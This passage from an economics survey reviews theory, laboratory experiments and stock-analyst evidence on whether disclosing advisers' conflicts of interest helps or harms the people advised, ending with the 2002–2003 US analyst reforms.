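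However, investors don't always benefit when analysts care more about the future. If analysts care little about it, making them care slightly more leads aligned analysts to do more research. If they already care a lot, the same change leads aligned analysts to do less, because investors respond more strongly to the first report, which both types make truthfully, than to the second. Meng proves this for research costs that rise steeply enough, and finds that investors' welfare moves in the same direction as research under a further condition on costs.

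The two results apply to different advisers. Morris's distortion is the greater danger when advisers have similar information or when biased advisers expect to leave soon. Meng's result requires patient biased advisers and research that stays useful in later periods, such as research that builds knowledge of an industry. If research improved only the current report and advisers cared enough about the future, neither type would do any research in the first period. Meng also assumes that research costs both types the same, which rules out a biased analyst with privileged access to a firm's managers. The theory gives no general answer for intermediate levels of concern about the future.

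### Expert panels and the excuse of a known leaning

Advisers also want to be known as competent, and disclosing their conflicts of interest can weaken this incentive. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026), a September preprint, studies panels whose members file named reports, such as a committee assessing a drug, which may include members who have consulted for the drug's maker.

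Each expert receives a yes-or-no signal about the state. Skilled experts are right more often, but nobody, including the experts, knows who is skilled. Each expert also leans towards "yes" or "no" and dislikes reporting against his leaning. When his signal contradicts his leaning, he follows the signal only if the expected gain in reputation for skill outweighs that dislike. Unlike the earlier advisers, he doesn't care what the decision maker does.

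Before the experts report, an auditor commits to one of three disclosure rules: publish nothing about the experts' leanings, each expert's leaning by name, or only how many experts lean each way. The auditor applies the rule once the reports are final. The public later learns the true state and judges each expert's skill.

When the public knows an expert's leaning, his reputation gains less from reporting evidence against it. Suppose half of all experts are skilled and right 80% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. If an expert reports against his known leaning, the probability that he is skilled rises from 50% to 57% if he is right and falls to 33% if he is wrong. Given how often his signal is right, it stays at 50% on average. If he follows his leaning instead, the public learns little about his skill, because most experts with that leaning would have said the same. When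 experts follow contrary evidence only 10% of the time, following it raises an expert's expected reputation by just 0.2 percentage points. If leanings are secret, the public can't attribute his report to his leaning, and the gain is 0.8 points.

Publishing only the count can work even better. Suppose six of ten experts lean towards "yes" but only five say "yes". At least one expert must have reported against his leaning, but the public can't tell who. If "no" turns out to be correct, everyone who said "no" may deserve some credit, and the public can't be sure that any particular "yes" came from an expert who was following his leaning. One expert's report therefore affects how the public interprets the others.

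In a large panel where almost everyone follows his leaning, the incentive to follow contrary evidence is four times as strong under secrecy as under naming, and five times as strong under the count as under naming. The count's advantage over secrecy depends on the size of the panel. With one expert, the count is the same as naming him. With three, it gives 58% of the incentive under secrecy. It overtakes secrecy only at ten experts, and at fifty it gives 120% of the incentive under secrecy.

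### What the count preserves, and where the result stops

If experts behave the same way under both rules, the decision maker learns as much about the state from the count as from the full list of names. Suppose one expert leans toward "yes" and another toward "no", and they file one "yes" and one "no". Either both followed their leanings or both went against them. In each case, the two reports are as likely when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no", so finding out which happened tells her nothing more about the state. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this result holds for panels of any size, even if the experts' leanings are correlated.

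The result doesn't hold for every kind of leaning. In a counterexample from the paper, leanings affect reports less symmetrically, so the same two reports and the same count can favour one state by nearly two to one, or the other state by more than three to one, depending on which expert has which leaning.

The stronger incentive changes what experts report only in some cases. Lukyanov and Salakhov combine the weight of careers, the share of experts who lose little by being candid, and how much a correct report reveals about skill into a single index. When the index is between 0.8 and a ceiling that depends on the experts' accuracy, a large enough panel has an informative equilibrium under the count, while under naming or secrecy every expert follows his leaning. In the example above, where signals are right 70% of the time on average, the ceiling is 0.84, and the panel needs 82 members at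 an index of 0.82. The range is empty if signals are right more than about 72% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the ceiling rises to 0.96, and 13 experts are enough at an index of 0.95.

Even then, the equilibrium in which everyone follows his leaning exists under the count, but it disappears if each expert has a small chance of being forced to follow his signal. Lukyanov and Salakhov compare only three rules and consider only strategies in which all experts use the same cutoff for the cost of candour.

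The auditor must also be able to verify the leanings and keep the names confidential. If outsiders can infer each expert's leaning from his employer or his funding, publishing only the count doesn't hide who leans which way. The results also don't cover the case where experts see the count before reporting, since they could adjust their reports to it.

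## Laboratory experiments on hidden and disclosed conflicts of interest

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups of advisers the same conflict of interest, disclose it only to one group's clients, and measure how close each group's clients come to the right answer. Researchers have used "hidden" in two senses. Economists usually tell clients how likely each bias is and conceal only which one their adviser has, as in the models. Psychologists usually say nothing about bias, so clients may not suspect a conflict.

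### When clients know the odds

Chung and Harbaugh tested their model of the salesperson on 80 students at Indiana University in 2011. In each of four sessions, ten students played consultants and ten played clients. The consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was better, and recommended one. The client earned $10 from the better project and nothing from the other. She could also reject both and take an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10. Only she could see that amount, and the consultant earned nothing if she took the alternative.

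The students played several versions of the game for ten rounds each, with a new partner every round, and were paid for one randomly chosen round of each version. In the first version, the consultant earned $8 whichever project the client took. In the second, he earned $10 if the client took A and $5 if the client took B. The client knew the consultant's payments in both versions. In the third, each consultant was equally likely to have either set of payments, and the client knew these odds but not which set the consultant had.

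The table shows the results of the last five rounds of each version. A false recommendation of A means that the consultant recommended A when B was better.

| Consultant | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Client accepts A | Client accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be unbiased | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Known to earn more on A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Earns more on A, client unsure | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
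| Unbiased, client unsure | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

Unbiased consultants rarely lied when clients knew they were unbiased. When clients suspected them of pushing A, the consultants recommended B about half the time even though A was better. Morris's aligned adviser also avoids the message that would make him look biased, but he does so for his future reputation, while these consultants wanted an immediate sale. They didn't see the advantage of recommending B at first, but learned it over the ten rounds.

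Clients seem to have been suspicious of A, the project that a biased consultant would push, but not to have noticed that an unbiased consultant would push B to look unbiased. In the third version, a recommendation of either project was right about 66% of the time, so a client who cared only about her average earnings should have accepted either one 66% of the time. Clients actually accepted A 52% of the time and B 72% of the time.

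Disclosure helped in this experiment. If half of all consultants are biased and clients know which ones, the figures in the table imply that 81% of recommendations are correct, compared with 66% if clients don't know. The theory also predicts that disclosure helps, with equilibrium figures of 75% with disclosure and 50% without it if nobody minded lying. Advice was better than that because many consultants were reluctant to lie. Only 7 of the 40 lied at least 80% of the time when lying paid, and 8 lied less than 20% of the time.

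Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as one observation, so they have only four and can't rule out that clients' failure to suspect B was due to chance. Every session also ran the versions in the same order, so biased consultants may have lied more in the third version because they had practised in the second. Practice doesn't explain the unbiased consultants' behaviour as easily, because nobody had gained by pushing B before.

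The last version of the experiment shows a limit of disclosure. The consultant again earned $8 for either project, and so had no stake in A over B to disclose, but B was now worth only $5 to the client when it was the better project. Consultants falsely recommended A 62% of the time, because clients already leaned towards it.

### Exaggeration in place of vagueness

A consultant who has only two possible recommendations can lie or tell the truth but can't choose how far to exaggerate. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisers, each with a bias that only he knew, send messages at the same time to one decision maker. The advisers could choose among many messages, and the decision maker could choose among many actions.

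The equilibrium predictions did poorly. Advisers conveyed more information than predicted and consistently exaggerated. Their exaggeration increased over time, and communication unravelled. Minozzi and Woon find that neither limited steps of reasoning nor learning from experience fully explains this behaviour, which looks more like a naive habit of exaggerating.

In the uniform game, disclosing a bias does harm only if advisers respond by becoming vaguer, and helps if they keep to linear exaggeration. The advisers in Minozzi and Woon's experiment were closer to linear exaggeration than to the intervals that the theory predicts. But their exaggeration kept growing, so a decision maker's correction that was right in one round would have been too small in a later one.

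The amount of exaggeration may also depend on features the models leave out. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, studied competing advisers who differed in how much they disliked lying. They tried to influence that dislike by describing the game in political language to only some participants. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suggest that the restricted messages in most experiments of this kind may artificially encourage exaggeration.

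### Coins in a jar

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the value of six jars of coins. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16.

Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that its value was between $10 and $30. Decision makers didn't know the range and saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They read an adviser's suggestion and then wrote down an estimate. A decision maker earned $5 if her estimate was within 50 cents of the true value, less if it was further off, and nothing if it was off by more than $5.

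In the aligned treatment, advisers earned money on the same scale as decision makers. In the other two treatments, an adviser earned more the further the decision maker's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In one of these, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the decision maker that the adviser's pay depended on how high the decision maker's estimate was. The other had no note. Decision makers never saw the advisers' instructions, and nobody told them how likely a conflict was.

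| Average | Aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Decision maker's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of her error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Her earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| His earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Decision makers discounted the suggestions more, but the average gap between the suggestions and their estimates grew by only about $2.50, from $5.17 to $7.64. Their errors grew by 30%, which is a statistically clear increase, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, which is borderline significant (p = 0.052).

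The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar and the inflated suggestions partly corrected for this. Individual estimates were nonetheless further from the truth than without disclosure, probably in part because suggestions varied much more, with a standard deviation of $8.40 instead of $4.81. A decision maker could learn from the note what her adviser was paid for, but not whether he was one of those who exaggerated a lot.

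To remove the effect of underestimation, Cain also measured errors against aligned advisers' private estimates of each jar's value. The average error is then $3.41 with an aligned adviser, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. By this measure, the hidden conflict also increases the error, although it appeared harmless in the table.

In a second experiment, which used tasks that people were better at, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each decision maker kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. Aligned advisers suggested about $204,500 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 if their conflict was hidden and $255,394 if they had to disclose it. This time decision makers discounted significantly more under disclosure, which made their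 estimates more accurate. But they still didn't discount enough, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that they again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

### Why the jars do not test the equilibrium result

Mandatory disclosure can also hurt decision makers in Li and Madarász's model, but for a different reason. In the model, the decision maker's action is right on average after every message, whether or not she knows the bias, and disclosure hurts her because the advice becomes vaguer. In the experiments, disclosure hurt decision makers because advisers inflated their advice more and decision makers didn't fully correct for it.

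The treatments also differ from the model's two regimes. Under nondisclosure in the model, the decision maker knows the odds of each bias and is wary of the advice, whereas in the jar experiment the decision maker did not know the odds and may not have suspected a bias. Every conflicted adviser also wanted a higher estimate, so opposite biases could not cancel out, and the disclosure revealed the direction of the bias but not its size.

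In the jar game, an adviser never lost money when the estimate went up. If decision makers had fully understood his payments, then in equilibrium they would have learned nothing from him, just as a client learns nothing from the seller who wants the largest possible order whatever the client needs. Disclosure could still have hurt them by making useful advice uninformative, but it could not have led them to follow inflated numbers.

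A direct test would reward half of the advisers for estimates a fixed amount above the truth and half for estimates the same amount below it. All decision makers would know these odds, but only some would learn which way their own adviser was biased. In the uniform game with a bias of 0.2, learning this should make their decisions worse. Chung and Harbaugh's experiment is closer to such a test because clients knew the odds. However, its biased consultants all leaned the same way, and in their game disclosure should, in theory, help.

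### Why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser expects the decision maker to discount his advice, so he inflates it to compensate. In moral licensing, he feels freer to mislead her because she has been warned.

Strategic exaggeration also makes honest advice fail in cheap-talk theory, but the advisers in these experiments kept naming exact figures instead of becoming vaguer. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that the idea of strategic exaggeration isn't entirely logical. If a higher suggestion pays more, a selfish adviser should already have made it without disclosure, unless he felt guilty or feared that the decision maker would ignore an absurd number. But if he is aiming for a particular estimate, expecting a larger discount does give him a reason to suggest more.

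Loewenstein and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment in which many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected decision makers who knew about the conflict to dismiss obvious exaggeration. Strategic reactions can therefore go either way. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer. In another follow-up, people judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed his conflict.

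Not every experiment finds these effects. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) separated advisers' strategic reactions from moral ones by asking how they expected decision makers to react. Advisers didn't expect disclosure to change decision makers' reactions much, and they found deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it. Deceptive advice and mistrust were also equally common with and without disclosure. These results undercut both the strategic and the moral explanation, and suggest that disclosure backfires only when advisers expect it to hurt them or feel that it excuses them.

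### Why decision makers discount too little

To discount an adviser's advice correctly, a decision maker has to predict how much a payment will distort it, which is hard even if she knows the payment. She also has to stop the adviser's figure from influencing her own estimate. Psychologists have found that people's estimates move towards almost any figure they have just considered, an effect called anchoring.

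Cain and Moore tested whether warning people about a source's motives keeps its figure from influencing their estimates. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States and offered prizes for accuracy. Before estimating, each student had to say whether the answer was above or below a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have a motive. Students gave higher estimates after the high figures than after the low ones, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

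Decision makers may also misread disclosure as a sign of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discount conflicted advice more if the adviser must also say that the law requires the disclosure. A client who knows that the disclosure was compulsory has less reason to credit the adviser with candour.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that decision makers took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. The decision makers gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they received both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and his advice was clearly biased.

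Chung and Harbaugh's clients, by contrast, discounted advice too much. When they knew that the consultant earned more on A, a recommendation of A was right 68% of the time, but they accepted it only 45% of the time. Risk aversion may explain some of this. The clients also had no number to anchor on, knew the consultant's exact payments, and saw the result after every round. People may therefore discount too little mainly when the advice is a number and the adviser's incentives are hard to interpret, rather than in general. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that many rounds of feedback can teach people to respond properly to disclosure, but doubt that clients outside the laboratory get such feedback.

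### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

A decision maker may follow biased advice even when she knows another option is better. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with a choice between two lotteries, each a die roll for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In a trial without advisers, 98% of people preferred the first lottery.

In the first experiment, 240 members of the public took part at a research truck in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. The adviser gave the chooser a form listing all the prizes, along with his recommendation, and watched her choose. Conflicted advisers got their own roll of the die only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Some had to write this on the form, and the others were not allowed to mention it. Choosers who received no disclosure had no information about the odds of a conflict, and Sah and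 colleagues think the possibility probably didn't occur to them.

When the adviser had no conflict, 93% of choosers took the better lottery. When he had a hidden conflict, 42% took the worse one, and when he disclosed the conflict, 76% did. After disclosure, choosers trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about turning him down.

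Sah and colleagues then varied the prizes, the source of the disclosure and the privacy of the decision. This table shows how many choosers took the worse lottery when advisers had a conflict:

| Experiment | Participants | Conflict hidden | Organisers disclose it | Adviser discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 240 | 42% | – | 76% |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 124 | 30% | – | 75% |
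| Organisers disclose, adviser unaware | 144 | – | 53% | 75% |
| Organisers disclose, adviser unaware or aware | 252 | – | 43% or 60% | 77% |
| Choice in front of the adviser | 278 in this row and the next | 21% | – | 71% |
| Choice in private | see above | 12% | – | 42% |

Larger prizes made choosers more careful when the conflict was hidden, but not when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers found the advice easier to resist when the organisers, rather than the adviser, told them about the conflict, and easiest when the adviser didn't know they had been told. Privacy also helped. Among choosers who were told of the conflict and decided in front of the adviser, 71% took the worse lottery. The share fell to 41% when they could change their minds after the adviser had left.

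Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish two sources of this pressure: the panhandler effect, in which disclosing an interest sounds like asking for a favour, and insinuation anxiety, the fear that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of corruption. In a role-play with a recorded doctor, people who heard him disclose a financial interest trusted him less but said they would feel more uncomfortable turning down the treatment he recommended. This is weaker evidence than the lottery experiments because participants were only imagining their reactions.

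These experiments are even further from the setting of cheap-talk theory than the jar experiments. The chooser could read the full list of prizes, so the adviser knew nothing useful that she didn't. A chooser who cared only about her own prize would have ignored his advice in every treatment.

The advisers' behaviour gives some support to moral licensing. In the first experiment, 88% recommended the worse lottery with disclosure and 77% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Advisers whose choosers followed this advice could privately pick either lottery for themselves, and 62% picked the better one with disclosure, compared with 33% without it. Those who had hidden their conflict more often stuck with the lottery they had recommended, as if to convince themselves that the advice was fair. The difference in private choices was smaller and not significant in the second experiment.

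Most conflicted advisers in these experiments gave bad advice, so a loss of trust was justified. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, point out that studies of disclosure have often confounded it with poor advice. They ran six experiments with 1,766 participants on advisers who give good advice but still have to disclose a conflict. In this situation, any distrust that disclosure creates harms both the adviser and the person advised.

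### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all of the experiments with jars, houses and lotteries, the researchers imposed the conflict of interest on the advisers. Many real advisers can choose to avoid a conflict, as when a doctor refuses gifts from drug companies. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having this choice changes the effect of disclosure.

Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled. Decision makers saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate of the number filled was within ten. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. In the next two, with 101 and 248 pairs, advisers could choose to earn either $5 for an accurate estimate or $10 for one at least 100 too high. Without a disclosure rule, decision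 makers didn't learn how their adviser was paid.

| Experiment and rule | Advisers with a conflict | Average advice above the truth | Accurate estimates | Decision maker's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict imposed, hidden | 100% | 29 | 27% | $1.37 |
| Conflict imposed, disclosed | 100% | 92 | 13% | $0.65 |
| Conflict optional, hidden | 63% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| Conflict optional, disclosed | 33% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
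| Third experiment, hidden | 39% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| Third experiment, disclosure required | 16% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| Third experiment, disclosure voluntary | 24% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure made their advice worse, as it had with the jars. When they could avoid it, disclosure roughly halved the number of advisers who accepted a conflict, and decision makers did better because fewer advisers had one. Disclosure didn't make those who accepted a conflict more honest. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by 144 on average if the conflict was hidden and by 146 if they had to disclose it.

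In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79) than those who accepted it ($3.33). Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, although people may find such reasons easier to write down than a fear of looking corrupt. Whatever their reasons, the threat of disclosure led some advisers to refuse the conflict even though they gave advice anonymously and would never meet the recipient.

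The voluntary rule also offers a small test of unravelling. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict said so. Of the 20 who had accepted it, 11 disclosed it and 9 stayed silent, so silence always meant a conflict. Decision makers trusted the silent advisers less, rating them 2.6 out of 5, against 3.8 for the others. But the organisers had told these decision makers that their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein note that people often miss silence when nobody points it out. For example, films that studios don't show to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews.

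Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence from outside the laboratory, in the District of Columbia, where drug companies have to disclose their marketing costs. Spending on marketing there, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. They can't tell whether doctors turned the gifts down or companies stopped offering them, and a downward trend in one place doesn't establish that disclosure caused it.

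## Stock analysts' recommendations and investors' reactions

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what an adviser knew or whether the client's decision was right. Stock analysts are an exception. Brokerage analysts publish dated earnings forecasts and ratings such as "buy" or "hold", exchange records show how investors traded afterwards, and each company later reports its earnings.

Stock analysts have a conflict of interest because many brokerage firms belong to investment banks, which earn fees for selling a company's new shares or arranging its mergers. A bank that wants this work has a reason to praise the company. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that in the 1990s, analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. An internal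 Morgan Stanley memo set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". But analysts' pay also depended on their reputation with investors, so they couldn't ignore accuracy.

Investors see an analyst's rating but not the pressure on the analyst. They can find out which bank sold a company's shares, although Wang points out that this is costly, especially for small investors. Even if they find out, they don't know whether the analyst gave in to the pressure.

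### Earnings forecasts

Blanes i Vidal tested his model on 1.18 million forecasts of quarterly earnings, which 7,274 analysts made between 1993 and 2001. He measured each forecast against the consensus, which was the average forecast from the most recent day on which anyone had made one. He then compared the forecast with the company's actual earnings and with the change in its share price, relative to the market, around the day of the forecast.

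The figures below are for a company with a share price of $40. Only about one forecast in ten is as optimistic as the one in the bottom row.

| Forecast, relative to consensus | Average earnings, relative to consensus | Forecast minus earnings |
|---|---|---|
| −10 cents | −13.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 0 | −0.7 cents | 0.7 cents |
| +10 cents | +1.3 cents | 8.7 cents |

A forecast 10 cents above the consensus signalled earnings only 2 cents higher than a neutral forecast did, while one 10 cents below signalled earnings about 13 cents lower. On average, the share price rose by 0.15% after the higher forecast and fell by 0.7% after the lower one.

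Blanes i Vidal also ranked analysts by how often their earlier forecasts for the same company had been too high. When an analyst from the least optimistic fifth forecast 10 cents above the consensus, expected earnings were 6.8 cents higher and the share price rose by 0.27%. When the same forecast came from the most optimistic fifth, expected earnings were 2 cents lower and the price rose by only 0.02%. Investors reacted to bad news in much the same way whichever analyst it came from.

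These results match the model's predictions about bad news and distrusted analysts. The curve relating prices to forecasts also flattens as forecasts become more optimistic. It does not steepen again later, as it would if analysts were overoptimistic without knowing it.

Investors as a whole seem to have judged the bias about right. For every cent of earnings that a forecast really signalled, the price rose by about 0.08% after good news and fell by about 0.05% after bad news. If investors had taken forecasts literally, prices should have risen about as much after good forecasts as they fell after bad ones.

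The pessimistic forecasts fit the model less well. In theory they come almost entirely from honest analysts, so they should be accurate, but earnings fell short of them by 3.6 cents. This may be because companies' bad news tends to be bigger than their good news, for example because a firm that is about to disappoint takes all its write-offs at once. Pessimistic forecasts would then precede larger changes in earnings than optimistic ones even if every analyst were honest.

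That explanation doesn't account for the differences between analysts. Investors didn't discount bad news from analysts with a record of high forecasts, as they would have had reason to do if that record were a sign of low skill rather than bias. Other news could have moved forecasts and prices together, but Blanes i Vidal's results hold when he controls for the previous day's return and for other analysts' forecasts on the same day. The results depend partly on extreme cases. When he estimates the median price reaction instead of the average, the response to forecasts falls by about two thirds, though it remains significant.

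His evidence suggests that investment banking isn't the cause of the bias. Forecasts were more often too high when many analysts followed the company, and when the analyst worked for a small brokerage firm, which is less likely to have banking business to protect. He suggests that analysts flatter managers to keep access to them, and that analysts at small firms have less to offer in return for that access. But investors' price reactions don't support this explanation, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

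### When the analyst's bank sold the shares

Michaely and Womack studied a more visible conflict of interest. For 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 or 1991, they found 214 "buy" ratings that analysts issued in the following year. The bank that had led the company's share sale, called the lead underwriter, issued 112 of these, and other firms issued 102. The table shows average returns relative to companies of similar size.

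| Period | Underwriter's analyst says "buy" | Another analyst says "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| 3 days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| To 3 months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| To 12 months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend stocks that had just fallen, as if to prop them up. Investors reacted somewhat less to their ratings than to other analysts', although this difference could be due to chance (t = 1.55). Over the following year, the stocks recommended by underwriters' analysts did 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts. If investors had fully discounted the underwriters' ratings at the start, this gap should not have appeared.

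An underwriter studies a company closely before selling its shares. If that made its analyst better informed than the others, his recommendations should have done better. At 12 of the 14 largest banks, "buy" ratings on other banks' clients earned more than those on the bank's own clients, so the gap doesn't come from a few incompetent banks.

Poor returns don't prove that the analysts were insincere. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2003), in *Are small investors naïve?*, raise the possibility that a bank chooses to sell a company's shares because it thinks highly of the company, in which case its analyst's excessive optimism would be sincere. The conflict of interest also exists outside the United States. Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023), in *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, found that before regulators acted, analysts whose firms had managed a share sale gave more optimistic recommendations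 in both American and European markets.

Wang tested the prediction that biased and unbiased analysts differ only in the top category, using a larger sample of 21,619 ratings from 1993 to 2002. Stocks that lead underwriters rated "strong buy" earned 0.37 percentage points a month less than other analysts' "strong buys", and the lower categories showed no clear differences. But the evidence is weak. Wang calls the gap significant at the 10% level, but its t-statistic of −1.50 reaches that level only in a one-sided test. The gap is clearer among stocks followed by only the lead underwriter or only other analysts, which is consistent with biased analysts lying more when nobody can contradict them.

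Other studies find less harm. Bajari and Krainer (2004), in *An Empirical Model of Stock Analysts' Recommendations*, examined 12,719 ratings of large technology companies between 1998 and 2003. In most of their estimates, ratings were not significantly related to banking deals between the company and the analyst's employer. They depended mainly on public information and on what other analysts were saying. But 81% of the ratings came from firms that did banking business with at least one company in the sample. If those firms hoped to win more clients, their analysts had a reason to praise nearly every company, and comparing clients with non-clients would miss that shared bias.

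Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, find that banking conflicts made ratings more optimistic, especially during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. But they conclude that the market discounted the ratings properly even then, because a stock's performance in the year after a revised rating was unrelated to the size of the conflict. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, goes further and argues that the conflict was useful because favourable research let banks convey good inside news that companies avoided stating themselves for fear of legal liability. However, underwriters' recommendations had poor returns in Michaely and Womack's sample, which counts against Spindler's argument.

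### Large traders and small traders

Barbosa (2008), in *Manipulation and Information Acquisition*, points out that studies of analysts' bias make inconsistent assumptions about investors. Some infer bias from weak price reactions to conflicted analysts' "buy" ratings, which assumes that investors recognize the bias. Others infer it from poor returns in the months after the ratings, which assumes that investors miss it.

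Both patterns can occur if some investors recognize the bias in the ratings and others don't. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions. To measure investors' enthusiasm, they compared the number of buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades on the day of a rating and the day after. They called analysts affiliated if their firm had an underwriting relationship with the company they rated.

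In this early draft, large traders bought after an unaffiliated analyst's "strong buy" but not after an affiliated analyst's. Small traders bought about equally after both. Following affiliated analysts earned 13 to 15 percentage points a year less than following unaffiliated ones.

Large traders also adjusted for the optimism of analysts in general. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large traders bought after "strong buy", didn't react to "buy", and sold after "hold". In effect, they read each rating as one step worse than its name. Small traders took the names literally, buying after "buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

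Small traders reacted more strongly to ratings than large traders did. They may find it too much trouble to check which analysts are affiliated, but that alone wouldn't explain their reaction. An investor who can't tell analysts apart should still discount all of them a little, as the decision maker does in models where she knows only the probability that the adviser is biased. Small traders also gave no special attention to firms that never underwrite shares, even though such firms advertise their independence. They appear to have become warier of affiliated analysts only after the scandals of 2001 and 2002.

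Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, since an institution can split a large order into small ones. But order splitting would make institutions and small investors look more alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Small investors might also buy a stock because a rating draws their attention to it, whether or not they trust the analyst, but they didn't buy after "hold" ratings, which draw attention too.

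### What naive investors do to the models

The models assume that everyone works out what the adviser's messages mean. Blanes i Vidal notes that if all investors took forecasts literally, a biased analyst could mislead them just by adding his bias b to the truth. Prices would then rise linearly with forecasts. In his data the relationship is nonlinear, so the market as a whole does not take forecasts literally.

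Suppose instead that a share k of investors take forecasts literally, that the rest correct them, and that the share price reflects the average of their actions. Everyone who pays attention knows b. The analyst wants the average action to be θ + b, and forecasts have no upper limit. In equilibrium he forecasts

θ + b/k.

Suppose the best action for investors is θ, an analyst wants their average action to be θ + b, and a share k of them take his recommendation literally. He reports θ + b/k. The literal investors act on this number, while the others subtract b/k and choose θ, so the average action is θ + b, as he wants. Blanes i Vidal credits Ottaviani and Squintani with an equilibrium of this kind, in which the average action is too high but strategic behaviour destroys no information.

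Naive investors make the analyst's forecasts more useful to other investors. If the analyst's bias is b = 0.2 and no investors are naive, each investor loses 0.0608 in the best equilibrium. If half are naive, the other half learn the state exactly and lose nothing. The naive investors are wrong by 0.4 and lose 0.16, nearly twice the 0.0833 they would lose without advice.

In this example, educating only some of the naive investors does harm. The average loss across all investors is b²/k, which rises as k falls, because the analyst has to exaggerate more to move the price when fewer investors believe him. If k falls from one half to one quarter, the remaining naive investors' error rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the average loss doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. A real analyst who cared about his record would exaggerate much less. He also couldn't exaggerate this way with ratings, because nothing lies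 above "strong buy". He would give the top rating to many stocks, and even a sophisticated investor couldn't tell which of them he thought best.

Competition among analysts doesn't seem to protect naive investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that ratings were more likely to be too high for companies covered by more analysts.

### The reforms of 2002 and 2003

After the technology bubble burst, American regulators tried to remove the conflict of interest and make it more visible. In 2002 the brokers' self-regulatory body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), adopted Rule 2711, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted the similar Rule 472. These rules covered all brokerage firms (Madureira 2004, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*), while the Global Research Analyst Settlement of April 2003 covered ten of the largest.

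According to Barbosa, the settlement required the banks to separate research from investment banking and disclose more in their research reports. They also paid $875 million in penalties, $80 million for investor education and $432.5 million for independent research, which they had to distribute alongside their own.

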